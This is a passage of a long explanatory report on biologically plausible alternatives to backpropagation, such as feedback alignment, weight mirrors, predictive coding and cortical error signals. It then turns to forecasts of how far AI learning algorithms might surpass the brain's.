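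A brain could avoid the problem by sending every neuron the same signal, such as a burst of a chemical after a success. Each synapse would then strengthen if its recent activity tended to come before a reward. This rule is local, but learning gets slower as the network grows, because the activity of the other neurons obscures the effect of any one. When Lillicrap's team tried a fast version on a small network, the error fell much more slowly than with backpropagation. Adjusting only the last layer of weights, which needs no weight transport, hardly reduced the error.

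### Learning with the wrong feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found a surprisingly simple alternative, *feedback alignment*. They replaced the forward weights in the feedback calculation with fixed random numbers. In the two-weight network, this means replacing w2 with a constant b:

change in w1 = η × e × b × x

The rule for w2 stays the same. If b is 0.3, w1 rises by 0.018 in the first step, which is less than under backpropagation but in the right direction.

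If b is −0.3, w1 falls when it should rise. The output barely changes at first, because the rise in w2 makes up for the fall in w1. Then w1 becomes negative, and the output drops to −0.4, which raises the error from 0.6 to 1.4. The rule for w2 multiplies the error by w1, so w2 starts to fall too. Once both weights are negative, their product is positive, and the output climbs to the target.

| Feedback to w1 | First change in w1 | First change in w2 | Output after one step | Final w1 and w2 |
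|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (uses w2) | +0.048 | +0.030 | 0.455 | 0.91 and 1.10 |
| Fixed, b = 0.3 | +0.018 | +0.030 | 0.430 | 0.75 and 1.33 |
| Fixed, b = −0.3 | −0.018 | +0.030 | 0.400 | −1.12 and −0.89 |

The final weights in the table are calculated for very small steps. In the last row, the forward weight w2 has taken the same sign as b, so the feedback that was wrong at the start is now right. This happened without any change to b, whose influence built up in w1 and passed from there to w2.

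Learning with random feedback weights does not work from every starting point. In *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, an earlier version of the paper, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014) mapped the paths of the two weights when the feedback is 1. Most starting points led to a stable solution, but a small region led to a solution in which the feedback had the wrong sign. Starting with both weights near zero avoided the wrong-sign solution.

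In larger networks, the feedback is a list of numbers, one for each hidden neuron, and researchers measure the angle between this list and the one backpropagation would send. At 0 degrees they point the same way, and at 90 degrees the feedback is useless on average. In the 2016 experiments, the angle began at about 90 degrees and soon shrank, but never reached zero.

### From handwritten digits to photographs

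Lillicrap and colleagues tested feedback alignment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Over 20 runs, networks trained with feedback alignment misclassified an average of 2.1 per cent of the test digits, compared with 2.4 per cent for backpropagation. Feedback alignment still matched backpropagation when the team randomly removed half of the forward connections and half of the feedback connections. These results showed that forward and feedback connections did not need to be exactly symmetric, at least for easy images.

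On harder images, however, backpropagation did much better than the alternatives tested. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Random guessing gets 99.9 per cent of them wrong. Feedback alignment got 93.1 per cent wrong, while backpropagation in the same kind of network got 71.4 per cent wrong. The team also tried several versions of target propagation, in which the feedback path sends each layer a target pattern of activity instead of an error. The best version got 98.3 per cent wrong.

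Backpropagation itself scored poorly because the team had deliberately left out weight sharing, a feature of ordinary image networks that brains cannot copy directly. For the smaller datasets, they also chose network designs that suited target propagation, and they warned that better tuning might help the local methods on ImageNet. But feedback alignment also failed in two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, where Akrout's team found that it got more than 97 per cent of images wrong. The angle between its feedback and backpropagation's stayed above 80 degrees in most layers. At 80 degrees, only about a sixth of the feedback's magnitude lies in backpropagation's direction.

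One remedy is to give each feedback weight the same sign as its forward counterpart, without matching its size. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reports that this method, called sign-symmetry, reduced the error on ImageNet to about 38 per cent with ResNet-18.

Akrout and colleagues instead let the feedback weights learn, in two ways. In the first, the *weight mirror*, the network sometimes pauses its task while one layer fires at random. If a strong connection joins neuron A to neuron B, B's activity tends to follow A's, so the correlation between them indicates the strength of the connection. A feedback synapse that receives both signals can adjust to match that strength without direct access to the forward synapse. Because the weight mirror needs only random activity, the researchers suggest it could run during sleep or before birth.

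Their second method adapts an algorithm that John Kolen and Jordan Pollack proposed in 1994. A forward synapse and its feedback counterpart both change by the same amount at each step, and both also lose a small fraction λ of their strength. The equal changes cancel out of the difference between them, which therefore only shrinks:

difference after t steps = (1 − λ)ᵗ × original difference

If λ is 0.01, the difference falls to 1 per cent of its original value in about 460 steps. Each synapse can calculate the shared change itself because the circuit delivers the same two signals to both synapses.

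With ResNet-50, the weight mirror got 23.4 per cent of the photographs wrong and the Kolen-Pollack network 23.9 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent for backpropagation, so learned feedback had closed almost the whole gap. Both methods require orderly wiring, with each forward neuron linked to a partner in the feedback path. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) objects that the Kolen-Pollack method needs exactly matching updates, and that these are as biologically suspect as exactly matching weights. But the paper also found that the method can work well with some noise in the updates, which makes the objection less serious.

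### Predictive coding

All these methods keep the errors separate from the network's ordinary activity. In *predictive coding* networks, a hidden neuron's activity changes during learning, and other neurons represent the difference between that activity and the previous layer's prediction of it.

In the two-weight network, training fixes the output at the target of 1 and lets the hidden unit settle at the value h that makes the total squared error smallest:

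total error = (h − w1 × x)² + (1 − w2 × h)²

With the starting weights used before, h moves from 0.5 to about 0.79, which leaves an error of 0.29 at the hidden unit and 0.37 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error on its receiving side multiplied by the activity on its sending side, so the only error now used to change w1 is the one at the hidden unit. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise by about 0.029.

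w2 still affects how the hidden unit settles, because the pull from the output is w2 multiplied by the output error. The weight changes are local, but the feedback connection needs a copy of the forward weight. The two weights could come to match over time if weights decay, as in the Kolen-Pollack method, but simulations usually just set them equal.

For years, predictive coding worked only in fairly shallow networks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis, describes the main challenge as getting local rules to work in networks of more than ten layers on datasets such as ImageNet, let alone in large language models. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) rescaled the signals between layers, which let them train networks of up to 128 layers on simple image sets with competitive accuracy. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural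 Networks* (2025) used networks of up to 15 layers on a harder dataset, Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories of small photographs. The networks misclassified 44.7 per cent of the images, compared with 58.9 per cent for the best earlier predictive coding result.

Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, then trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet, apparently for the first time with predictive coding. They nudged the output slightly towards the target instead of fixing it there, let the network settle, did the same in the opposite direction, and used the difference between the two settled states to change the weights. The network got 33.8 per cent of the photographs wrong, compared with 32.4 per cent for backpropagation. When an answer counted as right if the correct category was among the top five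 guesses, the error rates were 13.2 and 12.2 per cent.

The two methods used the same network and the same number of passes through the data, but not the same amount of computing. On one graphics processor, backpropagation took 36 hours and the best version of predictive coding took 18 days, 12 times as long. A version that settles only once for each batch of images took 10 days and was slightly less accurate. The researchers expect better code to reduce these times. Time on a graphics processor is also a poor guide to how demanding the method would be in a brain, where the neurons' own activity would do the settling. But in 18 days an engineer could have trained a larger network with backpropagation, so the small gap in accuracy understates backpropagation's advantage on current computers.

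The ImageNet results are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | Rule | Images wrong (per cent) | Backpropagation, same type of network | Feedback without copied weights? | Without weight sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartunov and colleagues | Feedback alignment | 93.1 | 71.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Akrout and colleagues | Feedback alignment | 98.9 | 22.9 | Yes | No |
| Akrout and colleagues | Weight mirror | 23.4 | 22.9 | Yes | No |
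| Akrout and colleagues | Kolen-Pollack | 23.9 | 22.9 | Yes | No |
| Kerjan and colleagues | Predictive coding | 33.8 | 32.4 | No | No |

The most recent result is not the most biologically realistic. The weight mirror of 2019 solved the weight transport problem and reached a lower error, although in a deeper network. Every method that came close to backpropagation used weight sharing, and none of these studies trained a language model.

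### Using one weight in many places

Image networks usually contain *convolutions*, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the image. An edge looks much the same in the top left corner as in the bottom right, so a network that learns to detect it in one place can detect it everywhere.

The first layer of Kerjan's network shows how many weights this saves. Each of its 64 detectors covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so the layer needs 1,728 weights. The image has 224 × 224 pixels, or about 50,000 positions. If every position had its own weights, the layer would need about 87 million. Each weight would be trained on only one spot, so the network would need training images showing an object in many places before it could recognise it in all of them.

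Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, similarly apply the same weights to every word or part of a word in a passage, usually to many of them at once during training.

A synapse sits in one place and connects one pair of neurons. To imitate a convolution, thousands of synapses in different parts of the visual cortex would have to keep the same strength as each other throughout learning. Bartunov and colleagues say there is no evidence for this. Learning is as much of a problem as storage, because the change in a shared weight is the sum of the changes called for at every position where the network uses it. Weight sharing would therefore break the local rule even in a network that solved the weight transport problem.

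The visual cortex does have the other half of the design, local wiring, in which each neuron receives signals from only a small area. Bartunov's team trained networks with backpropagation and found that giving every position its own weights, while keeping the local wiring, raised the error on ImageNet from 63.9 to 71.4 per cent. The increase was modest on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The networks without sharing also needed more memory and took far longer to train, so the team had to use fewer detectors than it wanted. The increase of 7.5 percentage points was therefore measured on small networks, and it might be smaller or larger in better ones.

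Brains have some substitutes that this test did not include. A person can move their eyes so that different parts of a scene fall on the same part of the retina, and the same synapses then process each part in turn. Speech arrives one word after another, so the same synapses can also process every word. The main drawback is that this takes time. It also makes it harder to trace an error to its cause, because the error may depend on something the neurons did several seconds ago. A computer can store the activity of every unit for every word until the error is known, but a synapse would need some lasting trace of its own past activity.

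### Whether a local rule could be better

The experiments so far test whether a local rule can match backpropagation. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that the brain's rule may be better than backpropagation for the kind of learning animals do. In backpropagation, the weights change first and activity changes as a result. In predictive coding, activity first settles into the pattern the network should have produced, and the weights then change to preserve it. The team calls this *prospective configuration*.

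Their main example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should expect less sound next time but just as much smell. In a simple model of this, one hidden unit drives both expectations, and every weight starts at 1. A single learning step at a rate of 0.2 has these effects:

| | Before | After backpropagation | After prospective configuration |
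|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sound (should be 0) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Expected smell (should be 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation weakens the connection from sight to the hidden unit without compensating for the effect on smell, which also depends on that unit. With prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at a lower activity. The expected smell is then too weak, so the network also strengthens the connection to smell in the same step. It corrects the expected sound more slowly than backpropagation does, but the expected smell falls much less for each unit of correction. In this example, backpropagation also gets both predictions right in the end, but until then the bear might miss some salmon because it expects too little smell.

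Song and colleagues found similar advantages when they trained networks on pictures of clothes. Prospective configuration did better when the network had few examples, when it updated its weights after every image, and when it alternated between two tasks and had to remember the first. It also did better on three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

These tests were small, with only 32 neurons in each hidden layer of the standard network and CIFAR-10 as the largest test. Updating after every image suits an animal, which cannot wait for a batch of experiences, but it puts backpropagation at a disadvantage that engineers normally avoid by averaging over many images. The comparison also used backpropagation without the methods that engineers have developed to reduce forgetting. People's ability to learn from few examples may depend as much on genetically inherited wiring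 rules as on how their synapses change.

In their ImageNet experiments, Kerjan and colleagues nudged the output only slightly, and their rule approaches backpropagation as the nudge gets smaller. Song's team regards such weak nudges as unnatural and attributes the benefits of prospective configuration to large changes in activity. So the version of predictive coding with the best results on a large task closely imitates backpropagation, while the evidence that a different rule is better comes from small tasks. Nobody seems to have tested whether prospective configuration still learns quickly and forgets less in a large network.

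Song's team also compared the two rules with experiments on people. In one, volunteers moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. They learned that the push went one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. The experimenters then combined the red background with the push for blue. This changed how the volunteers later moved when the background was blue, even though they had not seen blue during that trial. A small network with prospective configuration reproduced the effect, because the push activated the hidden unit for the blue context. With backpropagation, that unit stayed inactive and its connections did not change. This is reasonable evidence that brains work out what situation they are in before they learn from it, but weaker evidence for prospective configuration itself, because a brain might identify the situation in some other way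 and then learn by a rule more like backpropagation.

### Looking for error signals in the cortex

Backpropagation and its best local substitutes need a different teaching signal for each neuron, or at least for each small group. If the brain sent every neuron the same signal, none of these rules could describe how it learns. This is hard to test because biologists rarely know what any one neuron contributes to an action, so they can't tell what its teaching signal should be. According to MIT's account of a recent study, many neuroscientists also doubted that living circuits were precise enough to send such signals.

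Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided the difficulty by deciding themselves how each neuron would contribute to the task. They connected a mouse's brain to a computer and picked two groups of four or five neurons, intermingled in the same small area of cortex. To earn a reward, the mouse had to raise the activity of one group relative to the other. Because they had set this rule, the experimenters knew which neurons should become more active and which less.

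They recorded from the body of each neuron and from its distant dendrites, the branches that receive many of the signals from other parts of the cortex. Several theories propose that a neuron receives its ordinary input near the body and its teaching signals on these distant branches. The team found that the dendrites carried signals related to reward and error. The direction of these signals depended on which group the neuron belonged to, and the signals predicted how the neuron's activity would change as the mouse learned.

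This is strong evidence against the idea that the cortex learns only from one signal broadcast to every neuron. It does not show that the brain uses backpropagation, since feedback alignment, target propagation and predictive coding would also send different signals to different neurons. The task also linked the recorded neurons directly to the outcome, so the experiment could not test the hardest part of the problem, which is working out how much a neuron many steps from the outcome contributed to the error.

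Detailed models may help to distinguish between the theories. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes a circuit that has separate neurons for errors and learns without pausing for a backward phase. Changing the strength of the teaching signal makes the circuit behave more like backpropagation or more like a rule that gives each neuron a target. The paper lists measurements that could distinguish its circuit from other models of cortical learning.

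### Which limits reach the rule

Brain tissue clearly limits the learning rule in two ways. A synapse cannot use the strength of a distant synapse, which rules out backpropagation in its usual form. Synapses in different places also cannot share one strength, which rules out ordinary convolution. The first limit reduces accuracy only slightly in image recognition, because learned feedback can replace the missing information almost completely. The second lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points in the one direct test on ImageNet. Nobody knows how much either would reduce the performance of a large language model.

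It is less clear that these limits come from growth. They apply to any device that keeps each weight in its own physical component and uses it there. Engineers who build analogue chips with networks of resistors face the same problem, even though the chips are manufactured rather than grown, which is why equilibrium propagation, the method Kerjan's team used, is popular with them. A digital computer avoids the problem because it stores weights as numbers in a memory that any part of the calculation can use. Growth may explain why brains lack such a memory, but that would need a separate argument about what cells can build.

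Slow signals might also limit the learning rule, though nobody has shown that they do. A predictive coding network has to settle before it learns, and Bartunov and colleagues argue that any settling process is likely to be too slow for an animal that has to act in real time. In Song's simulations, settling usually took about 60 steps. If each step took 5 milliseconds, roughly the time for a signal to pass from one neuron to the next, the network would need 0.3 seconds for each experience. That delay would make it hard to catch a ball but wouldn't prevent an animal from learning the smell of a river. Kerjan's network needed only ten rounds, and other models learn while they settle.

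The evidence so far suggests that noise and imprecise wiring don't rule out something like backpropagation in a brain, although researchers have often assumed they would. Lillicrap's team trained a network of 4,500 hidden units that fired at random, with probabilities that depended on their inputs, and it misread only 1.8 per cent of handwritten digits. That is an easy task, however, and the weight mirror's success on photographs came from a network without such noise. To measure how much these limits together reduce performance, an experiment could combine noisy units, learned feedback and separate weights at every position in one network, and compare it with backpropagation given the same amount of computing. None of the studies on ImageNet did this.

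## From engineering's lead over biology to better learning algorithms

Computers can follow learning rules that synapses cannot, though experiments on image recognition suggest that brains lose only some accuracy by doing without them. Some forecasters still expect learning algorithms to go far beyond the brain's, partly because engineers have outdone biology so often elsewhere. The reasoning has five steps:

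1. Where growth closes a design to organisms, engineers have often done much better.
2. Brains grow.
3. Some designs that growth closes to brains would improve learning itself, as well as its speed and scale.
4. Computers can use these designs.
5. Learning algorithms could therefore greatly exceed the brain's.

Brains grow, and computers already use some designs that brains can't, so the conclusion depends mostly on whether those designs make a large difference to learning. It also depends partly on whether engineers' successes elsewhere are good evidence about learning.

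### Choosing cases and measures

Engineers' lead over biology varies greatly, even among designs that cells cannot build. Copper conducts about a thousand times as well as the best biological wire, but a titanium bone would have less than four times the safety margin of a natural one, and chitons' teeth are harder than bearing steel. Using a design that cells cannot build can bring a huge gain, a modest one or none, so these cases don't show how large the gain would be for learning.

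The best-known cases may also be a biased sample, because people tend to compare machines with organisms where the machines have succeeded. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, writes that he would like a more thorough study of attempts to design something with an obvious biological counterpart. Such a study would have to include failures. For example, engineers have not made a machine that copies itself from simple ingredients as *E. coli* does.

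Whether engineering or biology comes out ahead can depend on the measure. A reader commenting on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an essay by the programmer Jacob Cannell, recalls an earlier exchange about birds and jets. Birds may use fewer calories per mile, but jets have a higher top speed and carry more passengers.

The same problem arises when comparing learning algorithms. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives 1.8 trillion connections as the best public estimate for GPT-4, a language model from 2023, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain. Yet such models store far more facts than a person does. This may be a sign of a better learning algorithm, but GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than a person reads. Cannell thinks its training data may have been equivalent to a thousand human lifetimes of experience.

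On other measures the brain is ahead. Forethought estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in 30 years of learning. In what it calls a toy calculation, it assumes that the first AI able to automate all AI research will need 10²⁸ operations to train and will then do as much useful work per operation as the brain. The AI's training would be 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. Forethought widens this estimate to between 100 and a million times, so engineers would have to make training at least 100 times more efficient to match the brain. In another article, Forethought describes today's algorithms as very data hungry but doubts that this would prevent very rapid progress.

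### Running the brain's rule on a chip

If somebody worked out the brain's learning rule and ran it unchanged on computer chips, any immediate improvement would come from better hardware rather than from better learning. Fixing the rule's remaining shortcomings would require a different algorithm.

The most obvious gain would be speed. According to Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Both figures are roughly a million times lower than in a computer.

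| Advantage of computers | Would the brain's own rule gain it on a chip? |
|---|---|
| Faster signals | Yes |
| More power and more connections | Yes |
| Backups and copies | Yes |
| Learning for longer than a lifetime | Yes |
| One weight used in many places | No |
| Weight changes that depend on distant weights | No |

Only the last two rows support the claim that growth limits learning itself. Even in those rows, growth may not be the cause of the difficulties, because manufactured analogue chips have them too.

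The distinction is less clear when fast hardware makes up for slow learning. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *Brain Efficiency* says it reached champion level after about 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. But the essay's own inputs, 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, give 400 million positions. That would be 4 million games, unless the program reused each position many times. AlphaZero also examined at least ten times as many possible future positions before each move as a person does. A fast chip would allow the brain's learning rule the same amount of practice without improving the rule.

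The brain's learning rule might also run slowly on a chip. Predictive coding, one candidate for that rule, runs slowly on a graphics processor. A computer that stores its weights in a separate memory also has to move them to the processor. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that moving a brain's worth of weights 3 centimetres, 100 times a second, would take about 300 kilowatts. A brain leaves its weights in place and moves only the neurons' signals, which are about 10,000 times fewer. Computers can reduce the energy used per example by applying each weight to many examples at once, so the energy needed to move weights doesn't rule out shared weights or backpropagation.

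### Seven guesses about better learning

In an August 2025 forecast for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate how far learning could improve beyond the brain's. They list seven possible improvements and guess how much each would multiply training efficiency. They don't sort the improvements by cause or by whether the brain's own learning rule would benefit, so the last two columns below are this report's interpretation.

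| Improvement | Guess | Orders of magnitude | Main reason the brain falls short | Different algorithm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 | Lifespan | No |
| More time on relevant material | At least 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Data | No |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 | Data | No |
| Freedom from physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 | Construction | Partly |
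| The best human gene variants combined | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Selection | Perhaps |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 | Selection | Yes |
| Better coordination between learners | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Construction | No |

The guesses add up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought considers the top of this range extremely high and suspects some double counting, so it narrows the range to between 4 and 10.

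Of the seven items, the one on physical constraints is closest to the argument from growth. It covers the brain's slow signals, lack of weight sharing and local learning rules. Forethought guesses that an algorithm free of all three would be 3 to 100 times as efficient. This contributes 0.5 to 2 of the total 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, or about a seventh at the top of the range. The other six items add up to 3.5 to 12 orders of magnitude, so the forecast's upper limit of 10 does not depend on this one.

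Slow signals belong in this list only if they restrict the algorithm, because Forethought measures ability gained for a given amount of computing. A chip that did the same calculation a million times faster would score no better. But slow signals do limit how many steps a brain can take in a row. *Brain Efficiency* puts the limit at between a dozen and a hundred steps for tasks that take a tenth of a second to a second, whereas a chip could take millions in that time. It is unclear how much the extra steps would improve learning.

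The brain's learning rule could benefit, without changing, from longer training, better data and direct communication between copies, which together account for 2.5 to 9.5 orders of magnitude in the forecast. At most 1.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude remain for better algorithms, even if the items on physical constraints and gene variants are counted there in full. That would still be a very large gain, roughly 30 to 30,000 times, but most of the forecast's range comes from training, data and communication.

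The item on gene variants even counts against blaming growth, because it concerns a possible improvement to a brain that would still have to grow. Forethought estimates that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning would add about 30 IQ points, so a 100-point gain would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation. It suggests that combining the best existing mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might achieve that gain.

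On fundamental improvements, Forethought points out that an AI could write a far more complicated learning algorithm than a genome can hold. The genome's capacity may limit inborn knowledge, but it is less likely to limit the learning rule. Programmers can write the training procedure for a transformer in a few hundred lines of code, not counting the general-purpose software it uses, and a genome could hold thousands of copies of that code.

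### Whether the brain has too little data

The largest of the seven guesses depends on Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb from language models that a network should train on about 20 pieces of data for each weight. Forethought counts around 10¹⁴ synapses in a brain and one piece of data a second, or about 10⁹ in 30 years. At that rate, a brain would need some 60 million years of experience to satisfy the rule.

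Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Forethought that a network of the right size could match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computing. This leaves about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each piece of data, so the size of the network follows:

6 × weights × (20 × weights) = 3 × 10¹⁹

The rule gives about 500 million weights, trained on 10 billion pieces of data. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had three times as many weights and came nowhere near human ability. The rule therefore cannot apply to brains in this simple form.

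Forethought itself calls the extrapolation naive and says that brains may follow a quite different rule. It also intends its totals to measure gains in ability from a fixed amount of computing, and thinks that savings at a fixed level of ability could be much smaller. But it calculated this item as a saving, so the figure of up to 100,000 times is weakly supported.

A large brain trained on little data may also be a good design for an animal that cannot live for thousands of years. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell points out that the same amount of computation could train a brain-sized network for one lifetime or a network a hundredth of the size for much longer. He thinks GPT-4, which was closer to the second approach, knew far more than any person but lacked much of an expert's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. If he is right, the two approaches produce different abilities,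 and calling the brain's approach simply inefficient is misleading.

### How reliable the range is

Forethought gives two reasons why removing the brain's physical constraints might help less than expected. Digital hardware has its own constraints, such as slow memory access. Evolution also fitted the brain's hardware and algorithm to each other, whereas the forecast covers a period in which AI improves its own software on existing chips.

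Readers of the forecast were more concerned about where the numbers came from. Davidson said he had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess how large each would be and had others review the results. One reader asked why fundamental improvements should give a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely restrict the answer. Davidson agreed that this estimate was especially ungrounded and that he had probably understated the uncertainty. Forethought now says that the gains from fundamental improvements and from lifting physical constraints could plausibly exceed its upper estimates.

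The upper limit mainly affects the chance of the most dramatic outcomes. When Davidson raised it from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of three years' progress within one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress within one year rose from around 15 per cent to around 25 per cent.

Another problem is that adding the seven low guesses, and then the seven high ones, gives the totals if everything goes badly or everything goes well. If the seven were independent, and every order of magnitude within each range were equally likely, the total would average 9. It would exceed 10 only about a quarter of the time and fall below 6 about 1% of the time. But the improvements are not independent. For example, weight sharing partly solves the shortage of data per weight that Forethought counts separately.

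Past progress gives little support for the larger figures. Forethought cites research by Epoch, a group that tracks AI trends, which found that the computing needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years. Epoch found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. The GPT-2 figure measures savings at a fixed level of ability, however, so it could miss larger gains at the frontier. One reader suggested transistors as a more encouraging precedent, because their cost fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started far behind what evolution had produced. Rapid progress while catching up with biology is weak evidence about how far engineers can go after overtaking it.

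### The case that brains are near a limit

*Brain Efficiency* concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be, given 10 watts of power, a size limited by cooling and about 10 billion steps of experience. Cannell estimates that the brain's wiring and its synapses each need a minimum of about 0.1 to 1 watt. Since the whole brain uses about 10 watts, he thinks it is within roughly a factor of ten of the physical limit for its size.

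*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputes this energy calculation. The dispute concerns hardware, and resolving it would give little evidence about the learning rule, because a brain could use almost the least possible energy for each signal and still learn inefficiently.

Cannell's evidence about the brain's architecture is more relevant. Artificial networks trained on natural images under brain-like restrictions, such as local wiring, develop features similar to those in the visual cortex. He takes this as a sign that evolution and engineers have found the same good solution. However, both searches worked under the same restrictions, so we can't infer from their agreement how much better an unrestricted design would be. Cannell himself describes weight sharing as an advantage that is difficult or impossible to implement in hardware like the brain's.

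Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that if the brain's hardware and software are both efficient, an AI would have little or no room to keep improving its own design. It adds that the way current models improve with scale may not be the best possible. A comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, apparently by Cannell, says that the whole advantage of silicon AI is faster thought. That advantage would come from hardware, since the brain's own learning rule would also run faster on a chip.

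One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* replied that an AI could build a brain the size of a factory. This is a strong objection to the idea that brains set a limit for machines, because a factory would not have to run on 10 watts or fit inside a skull. But the objection doesn't show that the factory would learn any more efficiently. Another reader, commenting on *Brain Efficiency*, thought the first step towards rapid progress would be algorithms as capable as the brain's, rather than hardware as efficient as the brain's.

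### Overtaking birds without matching them

Kokotajlo's comparison with flight shows how machines could overtake an organism while remaining less efficient. Before the first aeroplanes, nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or steered without crashing, and a sceptic could have pointed this out. Kokotajlo's assistant collected figures for early engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per unit weight. Kokotajlo argues that inventors with engines a hundred times as powerful could have succeeded with much cruder designs.

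He concludes that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work. His conclusion is about how hard it is to build a working machine, not how good a learning algorithm could become. Planes carry far more than birds but use energy less efficiently.

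Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to people's ability to learn from little data. A bird as wasteful as a plane would soon die, yet planes are useful, so AI might also be useful without learning efficiently. He acknowledges a better objection, that an AI running a company might have to learn quickly from few experiences, and that researchers have tried for decades to give machines this ability. He is not persuaded, because in 1895 somebody could have made a similar case about energy efficiency or steering in flight and been wrong. But he considers flight weak evidence, and says it would be strong only if other inventions had followed the same pattern.

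Machines have plenty of room to improve through hardware alone. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chips could do about six orders of magnitude more computing per unit of energy before reaching a basic physical limit, and that solar power on Earth could run about five orders of magnitude more chips. These estimates are rough, but they are better grounded in physics than the guesses about learning. Engineers could also use the extra hardware even if they never found a better learning algorithm than the brain's.
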